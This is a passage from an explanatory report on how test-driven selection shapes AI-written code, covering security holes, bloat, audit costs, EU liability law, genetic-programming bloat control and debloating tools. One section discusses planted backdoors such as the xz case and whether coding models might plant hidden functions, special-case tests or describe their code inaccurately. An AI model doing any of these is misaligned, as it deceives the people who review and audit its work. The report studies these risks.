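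The newer results show little sign of such a conflict. Wu and colleagues added a sentence to the task prompts asking for secure code. For three of the four models they retested, the share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose by 15.6 to 21.5 percentage points, while the share that worked changed by at most 2.5 points. The fourth model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, hardly improved. Even with the added sentence, no model produced working and secure solutions for more than 46.2% of tasks. For current models, then, the functional tests seem to select little for or against security, and much depends on what the agent takes into account while writing.

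Security experts reviewed 120 failed attempts and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's old code from memory, including its security flaw. Such code is likely to pass functional tests because it had worked for years in the original project.

Writing more code didn't make the known vulnerability more likely. The shortest tasks involved filling in a function or two, about 155 lines on average, and the longest involved rebuilding about 4,120 lines. For every model, the share of solutions that both worked and were secure was at least as high on the long tasks as on the short ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that the code around a gap makes the agent more likely to repeat the original design. However, the security tests checked only for the vulnerability in the original project, so they could have missed others in the thousands of new lines.

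A change that passes its tests can also make a program less secure. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) had seven agent systems write or repair security-sensitive Python code. In 170 of 1,030 runs, the result passed the available checks but had a confirmed security hole. In 48% of these cases the agent had left out a protection, in 21% it had added an inadequate one, and in 31% it had introduced a new hole. The true number may be higher, because the researchers examined only the results that an automatic scan had flagged. All seven systems used GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now very old, so the rate is weak evidence about current agents.

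Later agents may fail to remove a security hole from the code even when that is their task. In *SecProbe* (2026), no combination of model and agent software fully repaired more than 30% of 353 vulnerable programs.

### More tests passed, more severe bugs

If passing tests and safety went together, models that pass more tests should also write safer code. Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025), in *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, examined this with SonarQube, a tool that looks for faults without running the code. Their employer sells it. Five models wrote solutions to 4,442 Java tasks:

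| Model | Tasks passed | Lines written | Warnings per 1,000 lines | Warnings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCoder-8B | 60.43% | 120,288 | 32.5 | 3,903 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 61.47% | 196,927 | 26.2 | 5,159 |
| GPT-4o | 69.67% | 209,994 | 26.1 | 5,476 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.46% | 288,126 | 22.8 | 6,576 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.04% | 370,816 | 19.5 | 7,225 |

Sabra and colleagues conclude that passing tests does not directly correlate with quality. But in the table, models that passed more tests had fewer warnings per line and more warnings in total, because they wrote more code for the same tasks. A programmer may care more about the quality of a typical line, but someone who has to clear a whole program of faults must deal with all of them.

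The researchers put more weight on the comparison between the two Claude models. The newer one passed more tests, but the share of its bugs in the most severe class, "blocker", rose from 7.10% to 13.71%, or from about 25 bugs to 58. Blocker bugs per 1,000 lines also rose by about 80%, while all bugs per 1,000 lines fell slightly, from 1.22 to 1.14, so the larger share isn't a side effect of having fewer minor bugs.

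Nearly all of the newer model's blocker bugs were the same mistake. In 54 cases, its code opened something such as a file or a network connection and didn't make sure to close it. So the model had become more prone to this mistake rather than worse across the board. Short tests often miss it, as they do other causes of software aging.

The comparison also uses pass rates from only two of the three sets of tasks, but warnings from all the code, including solutions that failed. So it shows that a model can improve on tests while one kind of severe fault becomes more common, but not that the solutions that passed became more dangerous.

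### Functions planted on purpose

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), a lecture by one of the creators of the Unix operating system, gives the classic account of a planted function. Thompson altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled the login program, it added a secret password that opened any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he also made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete them from the source code, and the login program stayed compromised "with no trace in source anywhere".

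The altered login program would pass any ordinary test, because it still accepts the right passwords and refuses all but one of the wrong ones. A short compiler would hide this backdoor as well as a long one, since the source code contains no trace of it. Thompson's moral was that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself, and many projects now consist mostly of such code.

In 2024 someone who had spent about two years gaining the maintainer's trust hid a function in xz, compression software that is part of most Linux systems. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that much of the hidden code sat in files that looked like test data, although no test used them in the first affected version. The function became active only on certain systems and under certain conditions, and it seemed to avoid some of the tools programmers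 use to watch a program run. It was apparently meant to give an outsider access to servers through their remote login service.

Normal logins still worked, but they took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund noticed the delay, along with errors from a memory-checking tool, and traced both to xz. A test with a strict time limit on logins might also have caught the function, even if nobody knew it existed. Selection by tests can therefore remove a planted function that disturbs something a test measures.

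The checks had exposed a clumsy version of the code planted in xz. The next release contained changes meant to get rid of the memory errors, and the author altered the planted code to match, which should have made it harder to detect. If several versions of a planted function go through the same tests, those with the fewest side effects survive.

### Planting by AI models

People planted the functions in both cases. The studies of security holes above provide no evidence that AI models plant such functions unprompted in ordinary use, but they weren't designed to. Their tests measure whether a hole exists and don't measure whether it is deliberate.

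The expert review by Wu and colleagues comes closest to a check for deliberate holes, because the experts examined why each attempt had failed. The patterns it describes are omissions, copied flaws and careless shortcuts. But 120 attempts are too few to rule out rare cases: even if none involved a deliberate hole, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be about 2.5%. That bound also assumes the experts would have recognized a deliberate hole, but a well-made one looks like a mistake.

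Some known habits of coding agents resemble parts of a planted function. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), which classifies coding agents' failures, lists adding code that nothing calls and writing explanations that describe something fundamentally different from what the code does. Both can have more ordinary causes, such as leftover drafts and mistakes the model makes when describing its own work.

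Selection by tests gives no particular reason to expect planted functions from a model. Training encourages special-casing because it raises the score, but a function that stays inactive in every test does not affect the score. For the same reason, training on those tests would not remove a tendency to plant such functions if the model had it for some other reason.

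## What an auditor can establish about unread code

People outside a project, such as prospective customers, insurers, or a court after an accident, often have to judge its software. Auditability is how far these outsiders can establish what a program does, what it could do, and why each part is there. An audit usually also has to settle who is responsible if the program fails.

The line that spoiled the largest-of-three program shows how much these questions differ in difficulty:

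```
if m < 0: m = 0
```

Anyone can run the program on −3, −1 and −2 and see that it returns 0. It's harder to say why it was written that way. Returning 0 is a mistake if the program should return the largest number, but it may be deliberate if the result goes on a bill that must never be negative. The code looks the same either way, so the auditor needs a written reason or someone who remembers it.

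| Question | Effect of bloat | Effect of ineffective code | Effect of lost reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the program do on a given input? | Hardly any | None | None |
| Why is each part there? | More parts to explain | No effect from which to guess the purpose | The main obstacle |
| What else could it do? | More to read | The auditor must rule out an effect on every input | Leftovers look like features |
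| Who answers for it? | None | None | A problem only if nobody recorded who approved it |

Bloat does little to hinder an audit that only runs the program. Langdon's multiplexer programs consisted almost entirely of useless instructions, yet they were as easy to test as short ones, and running them on every possible input showed everything they could do. Ordinary software has far too many possible inputs for that, so an auditor has to read the code or use tools that analyze it.

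### The cost of reading

The Star's *The Big Bang* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes an unnamed financial services company whose monthly output rose from 25,000 to 250,000 lines of code after it began using Cursor. A million lines were soon waiting for review. The figures come from the head of a security company working with the firm.

A person needs about 40 minutes to review 1,000 lines of code, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *AI太会写代码，人类已经审不过来了* (2026), which gives no source for the number. At that speed, 250,000 lines take 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work. But studies of code review recommend reading much more slowly than this rate of 1,500 lines an hour.

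In 2006 the toolmaker Smart Bear analyzed 2,500 code reviews at Cisco. Its summary on CMCrossroads concludes that nobody should read faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 probably isn't looking at the code at all. Faster reviewers found fewer defects per line, though people may also speed up when code is simple. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, addressed some of these doubts by adjusting for developers' ability. Developers who reviewed code at 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects. They were reviewing their own programs, so an outsider, who would first have to work out the reasons behind the code, would probably need longer.

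The oldest and most thorough method is team inspection, which Fagan described at IBM in 1976 in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*. About four people each studied the code alone, then went through every branch together. The table uses Fagan's speeds for a team of four and leaves out the time for fixing errors. The last column assumes that each person reads for at most four hours a day, Fagan's limit, or about 80 hours a month.

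| Basis | Lines per hour | Person-hours for 250,000 lines | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huxiu | 1,500 | 167 | 2 |
| Cisco, fastest advisable speed | 500 | 500 | 6 |
| Kemerer and Paulk | 200 | 1,250 | 16 |
| Fagan, business applications | 709 alone, 539 together | 3,270 | 41 |
| Fagan, operating systems | 125 alone, 150 together | 14,700 | 183 |

At 200 lines an hour, two people could have read everything the firm wrote before it adopted Cursor. It would now need 16, and few firms will hire that many people to read code. Fagan's method worked in at least one business application, at the insurer Aetna, where inspections of the design and code found 82% of all the errors detected. So the 167 hours would be enough for someone to look over the code, but probably not for a review that finds most of its faults.

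Large changes make this worse. *Scaling Code Reviews* (Appajodu and Boyapati) reports that changes at the software company Salesforce now regularly exceed 20 files and 1,000 lines, while the Cisco study recommends reviewing at most 400 lines at a time. According to Osmani, the maintainers of the programming language OCaml rejected a 13,000-line change written by an AI because nobody had time to review it. The review would have taken 65 hours at 200 lines an hour.

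An auditor's reading time grows in proportion to the length of the code, including the parts that do nothing, because the auditor has to read those parts to find out that they are useless. Near-duplicates, which reviewers seem to tolerate, may take longer to audit than other code of the same length, since someone has to check whether each small difference is deliberate.

### What tools can decide

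An auditor could skip code that can never affect what a program does, but no tool can correctly identify all such code in every program. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its text looks. Unless all programs have such a property or none do, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

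A two-line program shows why. Here *P* can be any program at all:

```
run(P)
delete_all_records()
```

If the first line of a program runs another program, *P*, the second line runs only if *P* finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will finish. A tool that could always determine whether the second line runs would be such a procedure, so it can't exist. Rice showed that the same argument works for any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

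The theorem is about machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle a tool could go through them all. But a single kilobyte of memory can be in 2<sup>8192</sup> different states, which is too many to go through in practice.

Useful tools are still possible under the theorem, which implies only that each tool must fail on some programs, by giving a wrong answer or none. Much ordinary code is simple enough for a tool to analyze correctly. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, reliably finds statements after a `return` and values that the program computes but never uses. It can also list functions that nothing in the project calls by name, though some may still be in use because another company's software calls them or the program builds their names while it runs.

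Coverage tools record which lines run. A line that runs is reachable but may still be useless. About a quarter of random edits to a fully tested sorting routine, for example, changed no test result. Tests may also miss lines that can run. Dipongkor and colleagues found that existing tests ran only 27% of agents' new lines in Python projects, so those tests would not show an auditor whether the other 73% can run. Recording coverage while customers use the software leaves fewer lines in doubt. A line that hasn't run in a year of real use could be a leftover, part of the procedure for restoring data after a fire, or part of a planted function whose trigger nobody has used yet.

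Neither kind of tool explains why code is there. Both are most useful for choosing what a person should read or ask about.

### What human reviewers find

Programmers mostly say that they review code to find defects, but little of the discussion in reviews is about defects. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 comments from reviews of dozens of Microsoft products. Only 78 (14%) concerned defects, mostly simple logic errors, and five of the 78 were about security. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so the share that reviewers caught is unknown.

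The largest group of comments, 165 (29%), were suggestions for improving code that already worked. In 55 of these, reviewers asked the author to remove unnecessary or unused code. Almost one comment in ten was therefore about code that can pass every test. If reviewers stop reading code, projects lose a check on bloat as well as on bugs, and more tests won't replace the check on bloat.

The reviewers' main difficulty was "understanding the reason of the change", as one senior developer put it. Of 873 programmers who answered a survey, 91% said unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who know the files give different feedback, usually deeper and more detailed. Many reviewers asked the author in person in 20% to 40% of cases.

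An auditor of agent-written code often has no one to ask why the agent chose a particular approach, since even the person who approved the change may never have known. A model can explain the code on request, but without the original session, it has to interpret the code afresh, much as the auditor would. Its explanation may also be wrong, as when Claude Fable 5.2's explanations gave different numbers from its code. A saved record of the instructions and the session would be better evidence, but the auditor would have to read that too.

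### Review by AI

A language model can read every change to the code, faster than a person could and without its attention fading after an hour. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that an AI reviewer checking each change would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot website, before they reached users.

The estimate of a third covers only bugs that had already got past Anthropic's other checks, so it is a poor guide to the share of all bugs that such a reviewer would find, which could be much higher. But a warning prevents an incident only if someone acts on it, and reviewing old code can't show whether anyone would have. Anthropic also sells the model that did the reviewing.

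False alarms don't seem to be a serious problem at Anthropic. Osmani reports that engineers there mark under 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect, although some may ignore a bad finding without marking it. The share of changes that get substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. So many changes now get more criticism, even if people read less of each change than they used to.

AI review also finds faults that people have missed for years. Anthropic writes that its model Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious security holes in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a program for securing important software. Fixing the holes quickly enough has become harder than finding them. According to Huxiu, Firefox's developers fixed 271 holes that the model had found, many of which would previously have taken a leading expert a long time to discover.

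The main objection is that the reviewer may share the writer's blind spots. *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, an article from Stanford Law School, raises this about StrongDM, whose agents write and test code that no person reviews. Human testing is useful in large part because the tester's assumptions differ from the programmer's, and that difference shrinks when the same model does both jobs. Suppose two reviewers each find half the faults. Together they miss a quarter if their mistakes are unrelated, but half if they overlook the same ones.

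The evidence for shared blind spots is mostly indirect. In Iyengar's data on mathematics problems, many wrong answers were marked correct by most of the models that judged them. This suggests that using another company's model may not be enough to avoid shared blind spots, but judging answers to mathematics problems isn't the same as reviewing code. People also share blind spots, especially if they trained together or work on the same team. A firm that can't afford 16 readers gains a lot from an AI reviewer even if many blind spots are shared, but it shouldn't count a second approval from the same model as independent.

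### Tracing code to requirements

In aviation, a developer must be able to explain why each piece of important code exists. DO-178C, a standard published in 2011 that regulators in the United States and Europe accept, sorts aircraft software into five levels, from A, for software whose failure could cause a crash, to E, for software with no effect on safety. At the three strictest levels, the developer must link each piece of source code to a written requirement, and each requirement to the code that carries it out.

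The tests come from the requirements too. Once they have run, the developer measures which code they exercised and has to account for the rest:

| Why the tests didn't run the code | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| A test is missing | Add the test |
| The code is needed but no requirement mentions it | Correct the requirements |
| The code serves no purpose and can't run in use (dead code) | Remove it |
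| The code is meant for another configuration | Show that it can't run by accident |

Under DO-178C, developers must remove code that no requirement calls for, even if every test passes, whereas an ordinary test suite only rules out code that makes a test fail. Suppose the only requirement for the earlier example is to return the largest of three numbers, and the tests use positive ones. Coverage analysis would show that the assignment in `if m < 0: m = 0` never ran. The developer would look for a requirement behind it, find none, and delete it.

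The method is weaker at finding omissions. In the version whose author forgot about negative numbers, every line runs and belongs to the requirement, so the coverage report shows no problem. If nobody wrote down that customers may see only their own orders, code that shows them everyone's orders will have no missing links.

Coding agents could make this paperwork much cheaper, perhaps cheap enough for ordinary software. But if an agent writes the requirements after the code, they will describe whatever the code does. The bill that turns negative amounts into zero would then have a matching requirement, and an auditor still wouldn't know whether anyone wanted that behavior.

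### Who answers for the software

Companies are not always sure who has to fix AI-written code. The Star notes that this used to be the job of whoever wrote it. The Stanford article argues that the law has a similar problem: "Existing legal frameworks assume someone, somewhere, looked at the work." If an error that no person ever saw makes StrongDM's access software fail, the responsibility might lie with the engineers who designed the process, the company that made the model, or the company that sold the product. The article finds that no regulatory framework addresses this way of making software.

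The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The manufacturer is liable if a product lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect and someone suffers harm as a result. This applies whether or not anyone at the company read the code, and the company can't exclude the liability by contract.

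The directive also shifts some of the burden of obscure code onto its maker. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence and, where that is proportionate, to present it in an understandable form. If the company doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person has shown that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption, but that will be hard if nobody at the company understands the program.

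One defense is that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. The directive calls for an objective standard, so not having read the code should not be enough. Rice's theorem should not help much either, because it rules out a method that finds every fault, but the court would ask whether anyone could have found this one.

Victims may have to wait for these rights, because each member state has to write the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm update, reported in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, and that twelve others had drafts. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business.

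The Cyber Resilience Act deals with security before anyone has suffered damage. Since 11 September 2026, makers of connected products have had to report severe incidents and any security holes that attackers are actively using, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027, according to the law firm Skadden's guide *Get Ready* (2026). From then on, the European Union's *Annex I Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2024) will require makers to design, develop and produce their products with a level of security that suits the risks. *Annex VII Content of the Technical Documentation* (2024) will require the technical file to describe how they did so. A company could presumably write in that file that agents produced the code and other agents tested it, and the authorities would have to decide whether that process is appropriate to the risks.

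The concerns in the Stanford article are more justified for sales between businesses. The liability directive compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost private data, but it excludes property used only for work. A company whose access software lets in an intruder will mostly have to rely on its contract. According to the article, such contracts still contain disclaimers that lawyers wrote for software written and reviewed by people. If the customer asks how the vendor built the product, the vendor can truthfully reply that agents wrote it and that its test scores exceeded a threshold. The customer has no accepted standard for judging whether that is good enough.

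Osmani says each change needs a person who owns the decision to ship it. That person can be held responsible, but may be unable to explain or repair the program. Sachin Kamdar, who runs the AI startup Elvex, has a person review all of its code. Otherwise, he told the New York Times, something would break and the staff would not know why. There is some evidence that leaving programming to AI weakens people's ability to understand and repair code. In research that Scientific American describes, junior developers took a quiz after a programming task, and those who had used AI trailed the others most on questions about finding and fixing faults.

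## Penalising size and pruning what tests do not need

Removing unneeded code would save auditors reading time even if it fixed no faults. Researchers in genetic programming do this either by making selection favour shorter programs or by cutting programs down after they have evolved. Both approaches usually use tests to determine which code is needed, so they can remove code that is needed only in cases the tests don't cover.

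### Limits on size

The simplest remedy for bloat is a maximum program size, but many systems enforce it in a way that fills the population with programs close to the limit. Poli and colleagues explain that these systems copy a parent into the population whenever its child is too large, and parents close to the limit have oversized children most often. It is better to give oversized children a fitness of zero or to repeat the crossover with different cutting points. The limit must also leave room for a solution, so a rule of thumb is to estimate the size of the smallest program that could do the job and add 50% to 200%.

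Size-fair crossover changes the edits instead. The computer measures the branch it is about to remove and picks a replacement that isn't much larger. This counters removal bias, in which bigger branches replace small useless ones.

### A penalty that holds the average size steady

Parsimony pressure is a penalty on program size that the computer adds to the fitness score:

```
adjusted fitness = fitness − c × size
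```

The difficulty is choosing *c*. If it is too small, programs still bloat, and if it is too large, the search produces tiny programs that do nothing useful. Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, derived a value from Price's theorem, under which average size stays the same if size and fitness have zero covariance. With the penalty, that covariance becomes:

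```
Cov(size, adjusted fitness) = Cov(size, fitness) − c × Var(size)
```

Var(size) is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean size. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives:

```
c = Cov(size, fitness) / Var(size)
```

In the earlier example, three programs had sizes 10, 20 and 30 and fitness 1, 3 and 2. The covariance was 3.33 and the variance is 66.67, so *c* is 0.05:

| Size | Fitness | Penalty | Adjusted fitness | Share of parents without penalty | Share with penalty |
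|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 20 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3/6 | 4/6 |
| 30 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2/6 | 1/6 |

The penalty lowers the expected size of a parent from 21.67 to 20, the current average. The smallest program gains nothing, and half of the largest program's share goes to the middle-sized one, which passes the most tests.

The computer has to recalculate *c* in every generation. If the programs later grow to sizes 100, 200 and 300 with the same fitness values, the right value of *c* becomes 0.005. A fixed penalty of 0.05 would give adjusted scores of −4, −7 and −13, so the program that passes the fewest tests would rank first.

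The same algebra can make the average size follow a plan. To change it by *d* in one generation, the penalty must be:

```
    Cov(size, fitness) − d × mean fitness
c = -------------------------------------
         Var(size) − d × mean size
```

In the example, *d* = −1 gives a *c* of about 0.062 and an expected parent size of 19. Poli and colleagues report runs of 500 generations on the six-bit multiplexer, the task on which Langdon's programs grew to a million nodes. The method held the average size near 150 nodes in some runs. In others, the average grew by one node per generation or rose and fell in a wave between 100 and 200.

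These formulas are exact only if the computer picks parents in proportion to fitness. Tournament selection uses only the fitness ranking, so the same penalty can be too strong or too weak.

### Other ways to favor short programs

Instead of setting a size penalty, a system can prefer the shorter of two programs only when their fitness is equal. This suits pass-or-fail test suites, where ties are common. It does little in curve fitting, because two programs rarely have exactly the same error.

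The Tarpeian method picks some of the larger-than-average programs at random and sets their fitness to zero. In the three-program example, only the program of size 30 is larger than average. If the computer sets its fitness to zero 40% of the time, the expected parent size is 0.6 × 21.67 + 0.4 × 17.5 = 20, the same as with the penalty. The method also saves time, since the computer doesn't have to run those programs.

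Operator equalisation controls the distribution of program sizes, not just the average. The computer sorts programs into size classes, gives each class a quota, and admits a child only if its class has room. In one version, classes whose programs score well get larger quotas. The quotas stop crossover from flooding the population with tiny programs, which the crossover bias theory treats as the first step towards bloat. Experiments with this method have produced almost no bloat, though the computer has to create and discard many children.

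Luke and Panait (2006), in *A Comparison of Bloat Control Methods for Genetic Programming*, added nine methods to a limit on tree depth and tested them on four problems. Combining the depth limit with a method that penalises size generally worked better than using either alone. Different methods did well on different problems, so a team can't assume that the best method in someone else's comparison will be the best for its own problem.

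### When a penalty removes safety checks

Under a size penalty, any line that changes no test result counts against the program. A rule that prefers the shorter of two programs with equal test results would therefore remove the faulty line `if m < 0: m = 0` from the largest-of-three program, but it would also remove an untested check for a zero divisor. The penalty treats all such lines alike, whether they are bugs, needless precautions or necessary ones.

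A team could apply this rule to coding agents by generating several patches and keeping the shortest one that passes the tests. Some of the patches it keeps would probably delete the feature along with the fault, as Kali's did.

A size penalty may reduce overfitting when the data are noisy. *Overfitting detection and adaptive covariant parsimony pressure for symbolic regression* (2011) describes a system that shrinks programs when their scores on the training data no longer rise and fall with their scores on separate data, and otherwise lets them grow. This reduced overfitting on two real datasets, but the system used separate data to decide when to apply the penalty, so the result doesn't show that shortness alone protects against overfitting. A constant penalty could also shrink programs that were not overfitting.

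### Extracting the effective program

A less intrusive approach is to let programs grow and extract the effective part for people to read. Banzhaf and Bakurov did this with evolved formulas. Their system kept breeding from the full trees and used the reduced copies only for observation.

The full trees therefore kept growing. Banzhaf and Bakurov found that the reduced copies also grew after the first generations, though much more slowly. Extraction only shortened what a person had to read at any given moment.

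Looser extraction can remove too much. In one formula, the exact method removed a branch that the program multiplied by zero. The looser settings, which also merge branches whose outputs are only similar, reduced the formula to a single node. Banzhaf and Bakurov consider that result of little use.

Other systems put the shortened programs back into the population. This leaves the search with less code to process. But if useless code protects a program's children from random edits, the shortened programs will have more broken children. Selection could then make programs grow again, so the system would have to keep simplifying them.

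### Debloating ordinary software

Debloating means removing code that a program's users don't need. Debloating researchers use "bloat" more broadly than genetic programming researchers do, to include working features that a particular customer never uses. They hope that smaller programs will run faster and give attackers less to exploit.

Some debloating tools work almost entirely by testing. Chisel, for example, deletes some code, compiles the rest and runs the tests. If they pass, it keeps the deletion and tries another. Selection by tests keeps programs on the same evidence.

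To find out what such tools remove by mistake, Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (*Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, 2026) first pruned 11 programs by hand, most of them standard Unix utilities. They chose one function to keep in each program and retained every line of source code that served that function, handled its errors or made it faster. For `mkdir`, which creates directories, they kept only the option to create one with given permissions, which reduced the program from 5,673 lines to 2,967.

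Two of the researchers reduced each program independently. Their average agreement was 0.93, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the line between needed and unneeded code wasn't just one person's opinion. The table shows the average results of seven tools compared with the versions made by hand:

| Tool | Main evidence it uses | Needed code removed | Unneeded code kept |
|---|---|---|---|
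| Blade | Tests still pass after a deletion | 71% of lines | 9% of lines |
| Chisel | Tests still pass after a deletion | 73% of lines | 10% of lines |
| Cov | Which lines the tests run | 55% of lines | 24% of lines |
| Cov<sub>A</sub> | Lines the tests run, plus related code | 29% of lines | 57% of lines |
| LMCAS | Analysis without running tests | 5% of functions | 85% of functions |
| Trimmer | Analysis without running tests | 6% of functions | 66% of functions |
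| OCCAM | Analysis without running tests | 0% of functions | 80% of functions |

The first three tools removed most of the code that the programs needed. These programs may still work normally most of the time, because much of that code handles errors and unusual conditions. The last three tools kept nearly everything, needed or not. Their low removal rates are slightly understated, because counting whole functions misses lines removed from inside a function. But Bilal and colleagues also compared the code directly and found that these three generally avoided the faults of the test-driven tools.

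Better analysis can improve on both groups, but because of Rice's theorem, a tool that must not break anything will always have to keep some code it cannot prove is unneeded.

### What the tools removed

Many of the mistaken deletions were in code that tests rarely run. The original `mkdir` reports an error when the operating system fails to create a directory. Cov removed that report because no test had caused that failure. In `uniq`, which removes repeated lines from a file, Chisel and Blade removed the code that stops the program when a user supplies too many file names, so the shortened program went into an infinite loop instead.

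Other deletions were more dangerous. Chisel removed checks in `rm`, which deletes files, so the shortened version could keep deleting after its list of files had become invalid. Blade removed locks in `sort` that stop threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) from changing the same data at once. A program without these locks can pass its tests many times and fail only under a heavy load.

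In one case, Blade removed a line from `rm` that makes the program skip the entries for the current directory and its parent. When Blade ran the tests on this version, `rm` deleted the test machine's directory of basic commands, and Blade crashed. Anyone who lets a tool or an agent try out deletions should therefore run the tests in a disposable environment.

Partly removed features are dangerous too. Cov<sub>A</sub> cut gzip down to a version meant only for decompressing files, but left in fragments of the compression code. If someone tried to compress a file with it, the program could delete the original without producing a compressed copy. An auditor who found the fragments might well mistake them for a working feature.

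Bilal and colleagues argue that more tests can't solve the problem for errors that come from a program's environment, because existing test suites keep the environment fixed. That seems too strong, since a test can replace the operating system's response with an error, just as a test of the online shop can disconnect the database. Their argument does show that more varied user inputs aren't enough, and that someone has to think of each way the environment can fail.

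A broader comparison also gives little support for routine debloating. In *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools*, Brown, Meily and colleagues (2023) tried ten tools on 20 programs. Only 13% of their attempts produced a reduced program that was sound and robust. The resulting programs were typically not much faster or more secure. Some of the researchers had built two of the tools, one of which failed to reduce any of the programs, so they had little reason to exaggerate the failures.

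Removing code doesn't reliably make a program more secure. It removes an unknown security hole only if the hole was in the deleted code. Brown and colleagues also cite a study by Qian and colleagues in which Chisel's cuts removed some known holes from programs but reopened others that the developers had fixed years earlier. GenProg's patch had similarly reopened a hole in libtiff.

Some tools put a safeguard where the deleted code was. *SoK* (2024), a survey of debloating research, describes a tool called Carve that can insert code to stop the program before it reaches a part that the deletion has made unsafe. The program still loses a feature, but it doesn't keep running with missing checks. This is a sensible precaution for agents too, if stopping is safer than continuing.

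### Clean-up by agents

Unlike Chisel, a coding agent can give reasons for removing code. It might find that two functions do the same job, or that an early check makes five later ones unnecessary. It can be wrong about either, but it has more evidence than the test results alone.

The best-known account of regular clean-up by agents is OpenAI's *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), which describes a product for which Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote all the code, tests and documentation. After five months the product had about a million lines of code. Codex tended to copy patterns already in the project, including bad ones, so poor code spread.

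At first the team spent every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop", but it couldn't keep up. It then wrote down rules for good code and set up regular Codex tasks to look for violations and propose corrections. One rule is to use a shared function instead of writing another. Another is to check data where it enters a part of the program instead of guessing its form later. The second rule can justify removing repeated checks without relying on the tests. If the program rejects every invalid date on entry, later code that receives only the accepted dates doesn't have to check them again.

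The team also enforces limits on file size. Unlike size limits in genetic programming, these don't cap the size of the whole program, because an agent can comply by splitting a file in two. Short code wasn't the team's main aim. In some cases the team had Codex rewrite part of an outside library inside the project, which added code but made that part easier for the agent to inspect and change.

Lopopolo says people can review most of the clean-up changes in under a minute, and the system then merges them automatically. At Kemerer and Paulk's review rate of 200 lines an hour, a person can review about three lines in a minute. For anything longer, the team mostly relies on its tests and on reviews by other agents.

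Lopopolo gives no figures for how much code the clean-up removes or how often it changes what the product does. Refactoring, or reorganizing code without changing its behavior, has the same weakness as debloating if tests are the only check. The agents that Chapados and colleagues studied tidied their code without detectably changing the share of hidden tests passed, but those tests can't reveal changes to behavior they don't cover. A small risk also adds up when clean-up is frequent. If each change has a 1% chance of altering something that no test checks, the chance that at least one of 200 changes will do so is 87%.

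### Whether waste keeps accumulating

Asking an agent for short or clean code takes less work than cleaning up afterwards, but it may only lower the starting level of waste, as it mostly did for GPT 5.5 in SlopCodeBench. In LLaMEA, a prompt to simplify did keep programs from growing. It applied to the existing program at every step, so the model could remove old waste as well as limit new waste.

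Suppose that agents add 1,000 unneeded lines a week to a project that starts with none. The table compares several remedies, using invented numbers:

| Remedy | Unneeded lines after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52,000 | 104,000 |
| A prompt halves the weekly addition | 26,000 | 52,000 |
| People remove 600 lines a week | 20,800 | 41,600 |
| Agents remove 20% of all unneeded lines each week | 4,000 | 4,000 |
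| The same, but they never recognize a tenth of the waste | 8,800 | 14,000 |

Halving the weekly addition slows growth but doesn't stop it. Removing a fixed number of lines does the same unless that number keeps up with what the agents add. This may be why OpenAI's Fridays were not enough, since the team's hours were limited while its output kept rising. Removing a fixed share of the waste eventually stops growth, because the amount removed grows with the waste. In the fourth row, the total levels off when each clean-up removes 1,000 of 5,000 lines, which is what the agents add in a week.

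The last row is probably more realistic. An agent that treats an unnecessary fallback as good practice when writing code may also leave it in during clean-up. The waste that the agent detects levels off, while the rest grows by 100 lines a week. A falling count of rule violations would then be misleading, because it covers only the waste that the team has written rules for.

OpenAI's product was too new to show whether its clean-up can keep waste at a steady level. Lopopolo writes that the team doesn't yet know how coherent the structure of a fully agent-written system will stay over the years.

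## Hidden tests, generated inputs and proofs

Pruning shortens programs but doesn't improve the tests that guide it. A team can also make selection stricter by hiding tests from its agents, generating far more inputs than anyone could write by hand, or requiring a proof that covers every input. These methods take more resources than ordinary tests, and all of them miss some faults.

### Scenarios that agents can't edit

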